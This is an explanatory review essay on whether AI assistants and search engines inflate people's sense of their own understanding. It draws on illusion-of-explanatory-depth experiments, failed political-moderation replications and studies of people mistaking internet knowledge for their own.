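# Whether AI assistants inflate users' sense of their own understanding

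## What it means to overestimate one's own understanding

People often think they understand something better than they can show. Psychologists call one form of this the illusion of explanatory depth. The term comes from experiments published in 2002, in which people rated their knowledge of everyday devices, then lowered their ratings after trying to explain them. Looking things up can strengthen this mistaken belief, and AI assistants can give people a fluent explanation of almost anything in seconds. Experiments can test whether this leads people to overestimate their understanding further, but "I understand this" can express several different beliefs, and results for one may not apply to the others.

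A parent whose son has a vaccination appointment next week asks an assistant how a vaccine produces immunity, and gets three clear, correct paragraphs. A vaccine introduces a harmless version of a germ, a fragment of one, or instructions for making the fragment. In response, white blood cells called B cells make antibodies, proteins that stick to the intruder, while T cells help the B cells or kill infected cells. Most of these cells then die off, but some remain as memory cells, so the body responds faster when the real germ arrives. She reads the explanation once, nothing in it puzzles her, and she feels that she understands.

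### Feeling that one understands, and showing it

At this point the parent has felt understanding, which is how well a person says or thinks they understand something. Demonstrated understanding is how well the person can, without help, explain it, apply it to new cases and spot errors in it.

Petri Ylikoski's *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (2009) follows Wittgenstein in treating understanding as an ability. Someone who understands a thing can draw correct conclusions about it, including what would happen if something were different. The feeling of understanding often accompanies this ability but sometimes occurs without it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), Henk de Regt argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Philosophers still disagree about whether understanding requires special abilities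 or only those that ordinary knowledge requires, but that dispute gives no reason to accept the feeling as proof of understanding.

Ylikoski lists three ways to show understanding of something: acting on it successfully, predicting what it will do, and explaining it. The parent can't act on an immune system directly, so she has to explain and predict. She might start by closing the laptop and telling a friend how vaccines work. In *Seatbelts and raincoats, or banks and castles*, Flusberg, Mackey and Semino (2024) gave 301 people in the US a similar task. Participants read short answers to common questions about vaccines, rated how understandable each one was, and then wrote what they would tell a friend who asked the same question. The ratings measure how understandable the answers seemed to the reader. The written explanations can be marked for accuracy, though a person with a good memory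 may do well for an hour or so by repeating phrases.

Understanding is harder to fake when the question is about a new case. The parent could be asked how long the boy's protection would last if a doctor gave him antibodies from a recovered patient and no vaccine. The assistant's answer did not mention this, but a reader who has grasped what memory cells do can work out that the protection will fade as the antibodies break down, since the boy's own body has had little reason to make any such cells. The parent could also try to find one false sentence planted in a second account of vaccination. One of the incorrect items in the questionnaire that Flusberg and colleagues used would suit this test: "Vaccines contain new antibodies designed to deal with infections." It sounds right to anyone who remembers that antibodies matter but has forgotten where they come from.

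How well she does depends on how deep the test goes. In a survey of 149 people in *Factors Influencing Willingness to Share Health Misinformation Videos on the Internet*, 70.5% correctly answered that vaccines stimulate the immune system to produce antibodies, but only 36.2% could pick out how antibodies relate to antigens, the molecules they recognise. According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, people tend to assume that if they understand a phenomenon at one level, such as what they can observe, they also understand the mechanism underneath.

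Everyday language makes it easy to confuse knowing how to use something with knowing its mechanism. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that a person who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. Similarly, a parent who says she understands how vaccines work may mean that she knows what they are for and when her son should have them, and she may be right. To show that she overestimates her understanding, a researcher has to ask her how well she understands the mechanism and then test her on it.

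### Four different judgements

Suppose the boy's nursery now asks her to write half a page on vaccination for the other parents, and she does so with the assistant open. She can then hold four separate beliefs, and whether each is true depends on a different fact.

| Judgement | In the vaccine case | What would settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How well I understand the subject | "I understand how vaccines produce immunity" | Her demonstrated understanding: explaining, predicting and spotting errors with no help |
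| How well I did with the assistant | "This is a good page" | Her assisted performance: the quality of the page she wrote while using it |
| How well I would do without it | "I could have written this myself" | Her unaided ability: the page she would write without the assistant or any other source |
| How likely the assistant is to be right | "What it told me is true" | The accuracy of its answers |

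Any one of these can be wrong while the others are right. Suppose she is wrong only in thinking that she understands. The page is as good as she thinks, the assistant's answer was true, and she could write much the same page tomorrow with the laptop shut, because she has nearly memorized the sentences. But when another parent asks why last year's flu vaccine may not work against this year's flu, she has no idea where to begin.

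Or she does understand, and could easily explain the flu problem, but she overestimates what she could have written alone. The assistant chose the order, found plain words and kept the text to half a page. Alone, she would have written two rambling pages and given up on explaining the T cells.

She may misjudge the page itself. While cutting the text to length, she deletes the sentence saying that protection takes a couple of weeks to build up, doesn't reread the page, and sends it off believing it is complete. She knows that protection takes time and could write a decent page unaided, so her error is only about this page.

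Finally, the assistant may have added a date for the booster dose that is wrong for her country. The error doesn't affect her other three beliefs, because she leaves the date out of her page and it has no bearing on how immunity works, but she still trusts the date.

Studies and commentary often treat these beliefs as one, partly because they tend to go together when people work without tools. A person who writes a good page about vaccines unaided, for example, usually knows something about vaccines. Koch (2026) argues in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* that AI assistance weakens that link. Two people can hand in identical work and differ greatly in whether they could find an error in it, apply it to a new situation, or manage without the assistant. Koch's paper synthesizes other people's studies and proposes a model, so it mainly offers a way to sort existing evidence.

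Even without AI, a good result can hide poor understanding. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, retell a case from the 1690s, when Isaac Newton worked out which of three dice outcomes was the most probable. He calculated the answer correctly, but the explanation he gave in words was wrong and would have produced wrong answers for slight variants of the problem.

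Trust in the assistant differs from the other three judgements because it concerns something outside the person. Ylikoski makes a related point about scientists who rely on colleagues in other fields. They can't judge what a colleague knows from their own sense of understanding, so they rely on indirect signs such as reputation. The parent is in much the same position. The answer read smoothly and left her with no questions, which is some evidence of how well it suited her but very little evidence that the booster date is right. Shiffrin and colleagues describe a common illusion in which people who receive an explanation believe that the explainer understands the matter well and that the explanation is correct and complete.

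### The gap between judgement and fact

Metacognition is a person's monitoring of their own knowledge and thinking. Calibration is how closely people's estimates of their performance match their actual performance. Koch gives the standard example of a well-calibrated person, who is right about 70% of the time when reporting 70% confidence across a set of judgements. If the parent is 70% sure of each of her answers to ten true-or-false questions about vaccines and gets seven right, she is well calibrated, even though she got three wrong. If she gets only four right, she has overestimated how well she did.

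Confidence does not always rise with knowledge. In *Scientific and Folk Theories of Viral Transmission*, people rated their knowledge of how either the COVID-19 virus or common cold viruses work, and those with more accurate knowledge rated themselves lower. The less informed may not have seen what they were missing. The better informed may also have been thinking of everything science has yet to find out about viruses, which would make a low rating a reasonable answer to a vague question.

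A rise in confidence therefore doesn't by itself show inflation. Suppose the parent answers ten questions about vaccines before and after consulting the assistant. Before, she expects to get three right and gets two. Afterwards, she expects eight and gets seven. Her confidence has risen, but she still overestimates her score by one. If she had got only four right afterwards, the same rise in confidence would have left her overestimating by four.

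Some philosophers would doubt that reading an answer could teach the parent much. They argue that if understanding is an ability, like swimming, nobody can give it to someone else just by telling them things. In a reply summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stephen Grimm argues that a person who explains being late with the single word "traffic" seems to pass on understanding directly, and that the listener needs the right background. A parent who already knows what cells and proteins are may well have that background. Her feeling that she has understood could be largely correct, but only a test can settle whether it is.

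Studies that record only how well people feel they understand something can't show whether those people overestimate their understanding. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested whether text written by a language model helps people with charts that show how other AI systems reach their outputs. The text raised people's perceived understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale. This increase is equally consistent with readers having learned something and with readers only feeling that they had.

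### Compared with what?

A measured gap does not show that the assistant caused it. Suppose the parent overestimates her score by four questions after using the assistant. If she would have overestimated it by three after reading a printed leaflet, most of the gap comes from reading any clear explanation, and the assistant accounts for one question. Researchers cannot observe the same person's first reading both ways, so they assign people to groups at random and compare the average gaps.

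The choice of comparison group determines what the comparison can show. Comparing an assistant's users with people who consult no source shows the effect of getting an explanation at all. Comparing them with people who read the same words on paper isolates whatever the assistant adds beyond the text, such as tailoring to the user's question or the back and forth of a conversation. A search engine is the more realistic alternative for someone deciding how to look something up, but the two groups then differ in what they read as well as in how they come to read it.

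A comparison group can even reverse the conclusion. Suppose parents who use an assistant predict their scores on the ten questions and guess half a question too low on average, while parents who consult nothing guess a whole question too low. Parents are then modest about their knowledge of vaccines even without an assistant, and using one raises their self-assessment relative to their performance, which also makes it more accurate. Without the second group, one might have concluded that assistants make people modest.

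"Inflating" a self-assessment can mean raising it relative to actual performance or raising it above actual performance. An assistant can do one without the other. To find out which has happened, a study needs people's own estimates of how they will do, a test taken without help, and a comparison group. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that included the last two. In it, 704 people practised fraction arithmetic, some with an AI assistant and some without, and then took a test with no assistant.

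### What people do with the judgement

People act on these judgements. According to Ylikoski, who draws on the psychologist Frank Keil, the sense of understanding gives people the confidence to try things and signals when they can stop looking for more information, and its absence gives them a reason to hold back. The parent who feels she understands closes the laptop, skips the question she had meant to ask the nurse, and tells a neighbour that the boy will be safe to visit a sick cousin the day after his injection.

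A rough signal is still better than none, as Ylikoski also says, because nobody has time to understand anything fully. If the parent only has to decide whether to keep the appointment, a vague idea of memory cells will do her no harm. It becomes a problem when she advises the neighbour, or when the boy's case turns out to be unusual.

Each judgement also guides a different decision. People decide whether to check the booster date based on how accurate they think the assistant is, and whether to practise based on how well they think they can do without it. Maier and colleagues note that learners who use an assistant have to judge both whether it is helping them finish the task and whether they are learning to do the task alone. A student who confuses the two may stop practising fractions because the homework is going well.

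Confidence in oneself and confidence in the assistant can even be linked to opposite behaviour. Koch cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those who trusted AI more reported putting less effort into critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own abilities did more to evaluate what the AI gave them. This is a correlation, so it does not establish that either kind of confidence changed anyone's behaviour. But in an experiment with 249 people that Koch also describes, those who overestimated their own competence tended to disregard AI advice that they should have taken.

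## The illusion of explanatory depth

*The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), by the Yale psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, introduced the term "illusion of explanatory depth" and reported the experiments behind it. Most later research on the illusion uses some version of their procedure, which relies mainly on people's ratings of themselves. What the procedure proves therefore depends on why those ratings change.

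### How the experiment works

Rozenblit and Keil first taught people to rate their understanding of a mechanism from 1 to 7. The training used a crossbow as its example, with pictures of what someone at level 1, 4 or 7 could explain about it, according to Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that people then rated their understanding of 48 items, including zippers and can openers.

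Next, participants wrote explanations of four of the items. In Wilson's version, the instructions are to "state precisely how each step causes the next step in one continuous chain". Someone who gave the zipper a 5 might write that the slider pulls two rows of teeth together, then realise they don't know why the teeth stay together once the slider has passed. (Each tooth has a bump on one side and a hollow on the other, and the slider brings the rows together at an angle so that each bump drops into the hollow opposite.) They then rate the zipper again, and might give it a 3.

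People then answer a diagnostic question that requires knowing the mechanism. For one object, a hand pump, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) asked in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* how pulling up the handle gets air into the chamber. After answering, people rate their understanding a third time. They then read a short expert explanation and give two more ratings, one for how well they now think they understood the object before reading and one for how well they understand it after reading.

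People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain how something worked, and many other researchers have since found the same drop. Its size depends on the object. Wilson reports that in an earlier sample of 51 people who explained five devices, ratings fell significantly for four, by 0.37 standard deviations for the can opener, about 0.66 for piano keys and zippers, and 0.83 for a car's ignition system.

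### Why explanations might be special

Rozenblit and Keil tested whether the illusion was simply general overconfidence by running similar tests on facts such as the names of capital cities, on the plots of films, and on procedures such as cooking pasta. General overconfidence should make people's ratings of their own knowledge fall in every case. According to Silk-Eglit and Kurtz's summary, the illusion was absent for procedures and much weaker for facts and narratives than for mechanisms. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example that people who explain how to bake chocolate chip cookies do not afterwards report understanding it less well.

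Rozenblit and Keil offered several reasons for the difference. One is that people can see many of a device's parts. A person holding a zipper can work out much of how it operates, and may mistake this for knowledge they hold in memory. Another is that people confuse knowing what a thing does with knowing how it does it.

The other reasons concern how people find out that they are wrong. Someone trying to name the capital of Australia knows at once whether they have come up with a name. An explanation has no such obvious end point. People can explain a zipper by its slider, the shape of its teeth, or the properties of the metal, and it is hard for them to judge in advance how far they would get. Most people also get little practice at explaining how things work. They often retell films and follow recipes, but hardly anyone asks them to explain a zipper, so they rarely discover that they can't.

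### A different question the second time

The experiment could also be misleading if people confuse function with mechanism. If they take "how well do you understand a zipper?" to be about using one, a high rating may be accurate. When the experimenter then asks for a causal chain, they realise that the question was about mechanism, and they give a lower second rating because they are now rating how well they know the mechanism.

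Silk-Eglit and Kurtz had 83 students rate their understanding of 15 objects and then explain how the zipper and the hand pump work. Some students got the original instruction to rate how well they understood each object. The others were asked to rate how well they understood its physical and mechanical workings. With the more specific instruction, the drop in ratings after explaining disappeared for the pump and shrank for the zipper. Both groups had seen the original training examples, so the training evidently hadn't made clear what kind of understanding students were supposed to rate.

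This is good evidence that the wording matters, but the study was small and used only two objects, and nobody independently marked the explanations. Meyers and colleagues later told people, before they gave any rating, to consider whether they could explain the causal chain, and ratings still fell after people tried to explain. Since everyone in that experiment received the clearer instruction, it can't show how much larger the drop would have been without it. The two studies suggest that part of the classic drop comes from a vague question and that some of it remains when the question is clear.

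Silk-Eglit and Kurtz also had some students first compare the object with similar things, such as a zipper with buttons and Velcro. They expected this to help the students explain the object and so raise their later ratings, but the drop in ratings grew. The researchers suggest that the comparison may have shown students how much there was to explain, or that students may have rated themselves lower because the comparison was difficult. If difficulty alone can lower a rating, the size of the drop is a poor measure of how much someone has learned about the limits of their knowledge.

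### Specific gaps or a general loss of confidence?

On the usual account, a person who fails to explain a zipper finds gaps in what they know about zippers, which gives them no reason to lower their rating of how well they understand snow. Meyers and colleagues tested whether people would lower it anyway in three preregistered experiments.

In the first experiment, 240 people rated how well they understood six devices, explained one of them, and then rated all six again. Their ratings fell both for the device they had explained and for the five they had not. The perceived similarity of the devices made no detectable difference. The third experiment had 264 people and covered more varied subjects: zippers, speedometers, snow, earthquakes, trade with China and legal immigration. Again, trying to explain one subject lowered people's ratings of how well they understood the others.

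This experiment and the second one, with 327 people, also included a control group who copied out a description of a room in a house instead of explaining anything, then rated everything again. Their ratings fell too. In the second experiment, they fell about half as much as the explainers' ratings, which suggests that around half of the explainers' drop would have happened anyway. People may think harder the second time, or take the repeated question as a hint that their first answer was too high. Earlier studies usually found no drop in their control groups, so the share may vary with the set-up, but a drop measured without a control group could easily overstate the effect of explaining.

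Wilson had 69 students rate their understanding of twelve devices, explain six of them, and then re-rate all twelve. Their ratings fell further for the devices they had not explained. Meyers and colleagues had put all the second ratings on one page, which might have prompted people to adjust them together. Wilson's students rated the devices one at a time, and their ratings still fell for the devices they had not explained.

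Meyers and colleagues suggest two interpretations of this. People may hold many separate illusions, and failing at one explanation makes them doubt the rest. Or the experiment may expose ordinary overconfidence about everything, with nothing special about explanations. The results for recipes and capital cities count against the second view, although Meyers and colleagues cite an unpublished study in which explaining how to boil an egg also lowered people's ratings of other things. *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) provides further evidence against it. In its three studies with 607 people, power made people more overconfident in general but had only a small effect on the illusion. If the illusion were just general overconfidence, power should have affected both similarly.

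Some evidence also suggests that people do find specific gaps in their understanding. Wilson had assistants count the causal links in each explanation, where a link means one part acting on another. Students whose explanations had fewer links, or who thought they had left more out, lowered their ratings more for the device they had explained. Neither measure significantly predicted how far ratings fell for the unexplained devices. In the third experiment by Meyers and colleagues, people who explained speedometers then rated their understanding of speedometers slightly higher but lowered their ratings of everything else. The same happened with snow.

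Explaining something probably has two effects. It shows people how well they understand that particular thing, and they adjust their rating to match. It also makes them more cautious about their understanding in general. This caution may be strongest for things they haven't explained, because they haven't had the reassurance of explaining them reasonably well. But it doesn't necessarily make their ratings more accurate. If a meteorologist fails to explain a zipper and then lowers her rating of how well she understands snow, the new rating is less accurate.

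### Regression to the mean, and modesty

Regression to the mean can't easily explain a drop in a whole group's average rating when the items are fixed in advance. When ratings contain random error, people who rate themselves unusually high the first time tend to land closer to the average the second time, but unusually low ratings should rise about as much, leaving the average where it was. Regression would be a serious problem if researchers asked people to explain only the items they had rated highest.

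Wilson also tested the idea by bringing 133 students back about a week after they had explained six devices. Their ratings had risen slightly but were still well below the original level. Wilson reasoned that they would have returned to that level if the first drop had been random. The students rated devices that were new in the second session about as low as those they had already explained, and explaining the new ones produced no significant further drop.

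The caution may have lasted a week and spread to devices the students had not considered earlier in the experiment. But Wilson had no comparison group that rated the new devices without going through the first session, and people might have given low ratings to a humidifier or an air conditioner anyway. The returning students also knew they would probably have to explain something, and people who expect a test may give lower ratings without believing they understand less.

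More broadly, people who have just given a researcher a poor explanation may feel that it would look arrogant to rate themselves highly. Meyers and colleagues argue that their results do not fit this concern well, because a wish to look modest would not obviously lead people to raise their rating for speedometers and lower it for zippers. The copying group also rules out some versions of the concern. Still, no study that uses only self-ratings can fully separate what people believe from what they are willing to report.

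The wish to make a good impression may also raise the first rating. Meyers and colleagues cite research in which people overestimated their knowledge of inflation more than their knowledge of the stock market, and considered knowledge of inflation more socially desirable. Uneven dropout is another problem. In their third experiment, 119 people explained something and 145 copied text, which suggests that some of those asked to explain gave up. If the people who gave up were also less inclined to question themselves, the remaining explainers would look more self-critical than people in general. Meyers and colleagues reply that the effect was smaller in that experiment than in the previous one, even though more people dropped out.

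### Knowledge that other people have

The first rating may also be too high because people do not sharply separate what they know from what others know. Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb proposed this explanation, the community-of-knowledge account, in 2016. In Wilson's example, nearly everyone knows that humans need oxygen to live, but only a small fraction could explain why. The rest still feel that they know why, partly because other people do.

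Sloman and Rabb tested this with made-up phenomena. Wilson reports that people rated their own understanding higher when they read that scientists understood the phenomenon and that the explanation was easily accessible. Participants could not have already known how the phenomena worked, and reading that scientists understood them taught them nothing about the mechanism.

On this account, writing an explanation lowers people's ratings because it makes them work with only what is in their own heads. This could also help explain why ratings drop for other subjects. Once people realize they are being asked what they can explain alone, they may apply the same standard to snow and earthquakes. The account fits capital cities less well, because the illusion is weak there even though anyone can look them up. Perhaps people try to recall a capital while rating themselves, and so find out immediately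 whether they know it. They would be much less likely to compose a whole explanation of a zipper before choosing a number.

Relying on other people's knowledge is not in itself a mistake. Keil (2012), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, describes ordinary people's explanations as coarse and full of gaps, and suggests that scientists may not be so different, yet science works. People make a mistake when they assume they could themselves explain what others know. Separate experiments have tested whether search engines encourage that mistake.

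People differ in how strongly they show the illusion. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that researchers have found it in novices, experts and children. The paper's own data link the size of the illusion to how well people's memory performs under mental load. The power studies suggest that a person's sense of status matters much less. Expertise evidently doesn't fully protect against the illusion, so well-informed people can also misjudge what they can explain.

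### From zippers to politics

*Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) tested whether the illusion of explanatory depth helps sustain strong political opinions. In the first experiment, 198 Americans rated how well they understood six policies, including a flat tax, a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, and sanctions on Iran. After they explained how two of the policies would work, their average rating for those two fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on the seven-point scale.

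Fernbach and colleagues also measured how extreme people's positions were, as the distance (at most 3) from the middle of a scale from strongly against to strongly in favour. Among the 87 people who stated their position both before and after explaining, the average distance fell from 1.41 to 1.28. To check that these people were not just trying to look consistent, the researchers had the other 111 state their position only afterwards. Their average was lower, at 1.19.

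In a second experiment, some people explained how a policy would work, while others listed their reasons for supporting or opposing it. Listing reasons lowered people's ratings of their understanding only slightly, mostly among those who couldn't think of any reasons, and it left their positions as extreme as before. This makes sense if reasons can come from values or hearsay. For example, someone can oppose a flat tax as unfair without knowing how the government would collect it.

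In a third experiment, 92 people could donate a 20-cent bonus to a group campaigning on the policy. Among those with the strongest views, people who had explained the policy were less likely to donate than people who had listed reasons. The study seemed to show that polarisation could be reduced easily by asking people how their favourite policy works, because they would notice that they didn't know and moderate their views.

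Later studies failed to reproduce the 2013 finding that explaining a policy makes people's positions less extreme. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (Crawford and Ruscio, 2021) repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, and ran close and looser versions of the third with 343. The original analyses had used 112 and 92 people. None of the key effects reached statistical significance. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, a record of attempts to replicate the 2013 study, lists another failed replication by Walker and colleagues in 2023.

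In Crawford and Ruscio's experiments, people again reported understanding a policy less well after trying to explain it, but they kept their opinions. The original study made two claims, that explaining makes people aware of their ignorance and that this awareness makes them more moderate. Only the second has failed to replicate. People may reasonably feel that their view of health care never depended on knowing how a single-payer system would handle claims. Whatever the reason, lowering someone's estimate of their own understanding does not guarantee that they will act differently.

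### Overestimation before any assistant

All of these experiments compare one self-rating with another. Sloman and other researchers instead tested people on eight contested scientific topics and compared what they claimed to understand with what they got right (described in Brown University, 2022). Many people who said in July 2020 that they would definitely not get a COVID-19 vaccine claimed a "thorough understanding" of how one would work, but gave wrong answers to questions about how viruses spread and vaccines work.

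That comparison doesn't depend on anyone rating themselves a second time, so neither modesty nor a changed reading of the scale can explain it. Factual questions are an imperfect test of whether someone can explain a mechanism, and the pattern among people who refused the vaccine may not hold for everyone. Still, combined with the drop that remains after Meyers and colleagues subtract the effect of rating twice, the comparison makes a good case that many people overestimate how well they understand mechanisms. These people gave their answers more than two years before ChatGPT was released, so some of the overestimation that researchers find among people who use assistants was probably there already.

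## Mistaking searchable information for one's own knowledge

When Sloman and Rabb told people that scientists understood a made-up phenomenon, the people felt they understood it better themselves. A search engine gives people access to far more of others' knowledge, usually in under a second, and its users may start to mistake whatever it can find for something they know. Psychologists call this mistake knowledge misattribution.

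Learning from a search can look much like mistaking searchable information for one's own knowledge. Suppose a parent looks up why some vaccines need several doses and says afterwards that she knows why. If she can still explain it a week later without her phone, she has learned it. If she can't, or if she believes she knew it before she searched, she has misattributed the knowledge. Higher self-ratings after a search could therefore reflect either learning or misattribution. To tell them apart, researchers can ask about subjects that people did not look up, test people later without the internet, or ask them where each answer came from.

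Ward (2013), in *One with the Cloud*, traced the mistake to people's sensible habit of dividing up the remembering with those they spend time with. The psychologist Daniel Wegner called this arrangement transactive memory. In one experiment that Ward describes, couples who had been together for at least three months remembered more of a list than newly formed pairs did, and each partner mostly remembered things the other had not. People can easily tell when they are using knowledge from a friend or a library book, because they have to find the source and then wait for an answer or leaf through pages. A search engine offers few such reminders. It often responds before people have finished trying to remember, so someone with a vague sense of knowing the answer sees it on the screen, recognises it, and concludes that they knew it all along.

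### Ratings of subjects that nobody looked up

Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil tested for this mistake in nine experiments, reported in *Searching for Explanations* (2015). In a typical experiment, some people first searched the internet for explanations, such as how a zipper works, while others considered the same questions unaided. Then everyone rated, without looking anything up, how well they could explain unrelated matters, such as how tornadoes form or why cloudy nights are warmer. Because the searches didn't cover these topics, learning from them could not account for a difference between the groups.

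In experiment 1a, people who had searched rated themselves 3.61 on average on a seven-point scale, against 3.07 for those who had not. The difference was half a standard deviation, which puts the average searcher above more than two-thirds of the other group. In experiment 1b, participants also rated themselves at the start. Both groups began at an average of 3.21, and the searchers ended at 3.63 and the others at 3.15.

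The searchers had also read more and spent longer on the questions, and either could have made them feel better informed. So in experiment 1c, the researchers told searchers to find a particular web page and gave the other group its text, with the same amount of time to spend on it. The searchers still rated themselves higher on the unrelated subjects.

Another possibility is that searching changed what people thought the question meant. Someone who has just been using Google may take "how well could you explain this?" to include explaining it with Google's help, and a high rating would then be accurate. Fisher, Goddu and Keil addressed this in experiments 2a and 2b. They showed some people brain scans with different amounts of activity and asked which would look most like their own brain while they answered such questions. Searchers chose scans with more activity. This is an odd measure,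 since hardly anyone knows how active their brain looks, but people are unlikely to count the internet as part of their own brain. The researchers also explicitly told people not to consider outside sources, and searchers again gave higher ratings.

Experiment 4 tested what kind of search matters. People who opened a web page from a link, without using a search engine, rated themselves no higher than the comparison group. But people who used a search engine rated themselves higher even when the search turned up no useful answer or no results at all. Because they had learned nothing and had no success to feel pleased about, the result favours the idea that using a search engine puts people in a frame of mind in which they feel they have knowledge at hand.

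None of this establishes that the searchers were wrong about themselves. Mattes and Pieschl (2022), in *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks*, point out that Fisher, Goddu and Keil never measured how well people could explain anything, so someone who gives herself a 4 for tornadoes may be right. The experiments do show that having just used a search engine affects how people rate their knowledge of unrelated subjects.

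### Predicted scores and misremembered sources

Ward later ran eight experiments with 1,917 people and published them as *People Mistake the Internet's Knowledge for Their Own* (2021). In several of them, participants made predictions that could then be checked with a quiz. Sanchez (2022) describes all eight in *People attribute information they found online to their own memory*.

In the first experiment, people answered ten general-knowledge questions, either from memory or with Google. They then filled in a questionnaire on cognitive self-esteem, their opinion of how well they think, remember and find information. Google users got more questions right than people who answered from memory, and felt better able to find information. They also rated their own memory higher, although they had little need to use it during the quiz.

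In the second experiment, people predicted their scores on another quiz, to be taken without Google. Those who had used Google on the first quiz predicted higher scores. In the third experiment, people went on to take the second quiz, and those who had used Google did no better than the others. Using Google had therefore raised people's predictions relative to their performance, which Ward took as evidence that failing to notice the internet's contribution can make people overconfident. But predictions would also differ if people who answered alone had underestimated their scores.

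The effect depended heavily on how difficult the questions were. In the seventh experiment, people answered easy, medium or hard questions with or without Google. Using it for medium questions raised people's ratings of their intelligence and memory as well as their predictions. For hard questions it raised only the predictions, and for easy ones it changed nothing. According to the British Psychological Society, the researchers suggest that people can usually tell whether they know the answer to an easy or a hard question, but are less sure about the ones in between. For example, almost everyone can tell without searching whether they know the capital of France, but seeing a half-remembered name on the screen can feel like remembering it.

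In the final experiment, people answered 50 questions using their own knowledge and either Google or a direct link to the relevant Wikipedia page. After a short break, they saw the same questions mixed with 20 new ones and said whether they had answered each from their own knowledge, answered it from the internet, or not seen it before. Google users identified the source less accurately than Wikipedia users, and more often thought that answers they had found online had come from their own knowledge.

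This is the most direct evidence of knowledge misattribution in either set of experiments, because each answer did come from one source or the other. The comparison with Wikipedia is harder to interpret. People who have to find an answer in an article spend longer on the page and see more of it, so they have more to remember about where the answer came from. Google users may have forgotten the source of a fact they read in passing. They would still have credited themselves with something they had looked up, but because of an ordinary memory lapse that any quick source could produce.

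### Did the comparison group lose confidence instead?

All of these results compare people who searched with people who did not, so the gap could arise without search raising anyone's confidence. People who struggle with difficult questions on their own may feel ignorant afterward, and searching may only have spared others that feeling. This explanation is plausible because Meyers and colleagues found that failing to explain one thing lowers people's ratings of how well they understand other things. That effect would produce the pattern in experiment 1a even if searching did not change anyone's confidence.

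Coane, Cipollini and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of general knowledge test performance on self-ratings*, measured how much a hard quiz can lower confidence. In their first experiment, 202 people rated their knowledge from 1 to 7, completed a task, and then rated their knowledge again. One group answered 15 easy multiple-choice questions, another answered 15 hard ones, and a third ranked words by how pleasant they were.

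| Task | Self-rated knowledge before | Self-rated knowledge after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard quiz | 4.74 | 3.96 |
| Easy quiz | 4.68 | 4.97 |
| Ranking words | 4.36 | 4.30 |

The hard quiz lowered ratings by 0.78 points, more than the gap between searchers and non-searchers in experiment 1a. It also lowered people's ratings of their memory and intelligence, so failure at one thing can affect how people see their abilities in general. However, Coane and colleagues made failure obvious by telling people after each question whether they were right and falsely claiming that about half the population could answer it. People taking the hard quiz got 25% right, the score expected from guessing among four options. A second experiment dropped the false claim, and the hard quiz still lowered people's ratings.

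Experiment 1b included a starting rating, which makes it possible to check directly whether the same thing happened to Fisher, Goddu and Keil's comparison group. In this experiment, most of the final gap of 0.48 points came from searchers becoming more confident. Their rise accounted for 0.42 points, and the comparison group's fall accounted for the other 0.06. People may stick close to a number they have already given, which could have hidden some loss of confidence in the comparison group, but the same tendency would also have limited the searchers' rise.

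Ward's self-ratings are more open to the objection. In the fourth experiment, some people answered without Google and were then falsely told that they had got eight out of ten questions right. Those who believed this rated their memory as highly as Google users did. Those who didn't believe it gave ratings similar to those of people who had answered without Google and received no false score. Google users may have treated a good score as their own achievement, or people without Google may have rated themselves lower because they thought they had scored badly.

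The results for questions of different difficulty fit the objection less well. If failure alone caused the gap in self-ratings, hard questions should have produced the widest gap, but the gap appeared for medium questions. The objection also does little to explain the source test, in which people claimed to have known specific answers that they had found online. *Modeling Changes in Individuals’ Cognitive Self-Esteem With and Without Access To Search* (2025) cites a study by Hamilton and Yao in which Google users scored higher on cognitive self-esteem than both people who answered without Google and a separate control group. A loss of confidence among people who struggled with the questions would explain only the first difference.

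Using a search engine probably both adds to people's confidence and lets them skip trying to answer alone, which would show them what they don't know. The balance between these effects depends on the task. For someone deciding whether to study for an exam, missing that correction can do as much harm as added confidence, but the two problems have different remedies. If the trouble is that people never try to answer for themselves, having them try before they search may be enough.

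### Which part of searching matters

Ward tested that remedy in his fifth experiment, where some people had to write down their own answers before consulting Google. They then rated their abilities lower, and predicted lower scores on a later quiz, than people who had simply Googled the answers. The sixth experiment slowed Google so that results took 25 seconds to appear. People who used the slow version were no more confident in their knowledge, and predicted no higher scores, than people who had not used Google. In *We're Not as Smart as Google Makes Us Think We Are*, from the McCombs School of Business, Ward blames Google's speed, which gives people no chance to consider what they do and do not know.

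Slowing the search could have worked in two ways. It gave people time to try their own memory, and it made the information feel harder to get. The second explanation depends on fluency, the ease with which people read or retrieve information, which they tend to take as a sign that they know it. Flanagin and Lew (2023) examined fluency as a cause of these mistakes in one of three studies and found qualified support. But fluency can't fully explain the fifth experiment, in which people who wrote down their answers before using Google at its normal speed were still less confident afterward.

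Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, tested whether the inflated confidence comes from what people see on the screen. Across four experiments, they replicated the finding that people who search for explanations rate their ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. Two of the experiments showed that the pictures on web pages were not responsible. In the last one, some people did no searching but saw a list of search results, with a short preview under each link, before they read the explanations. They were as confident as the people who had searched.

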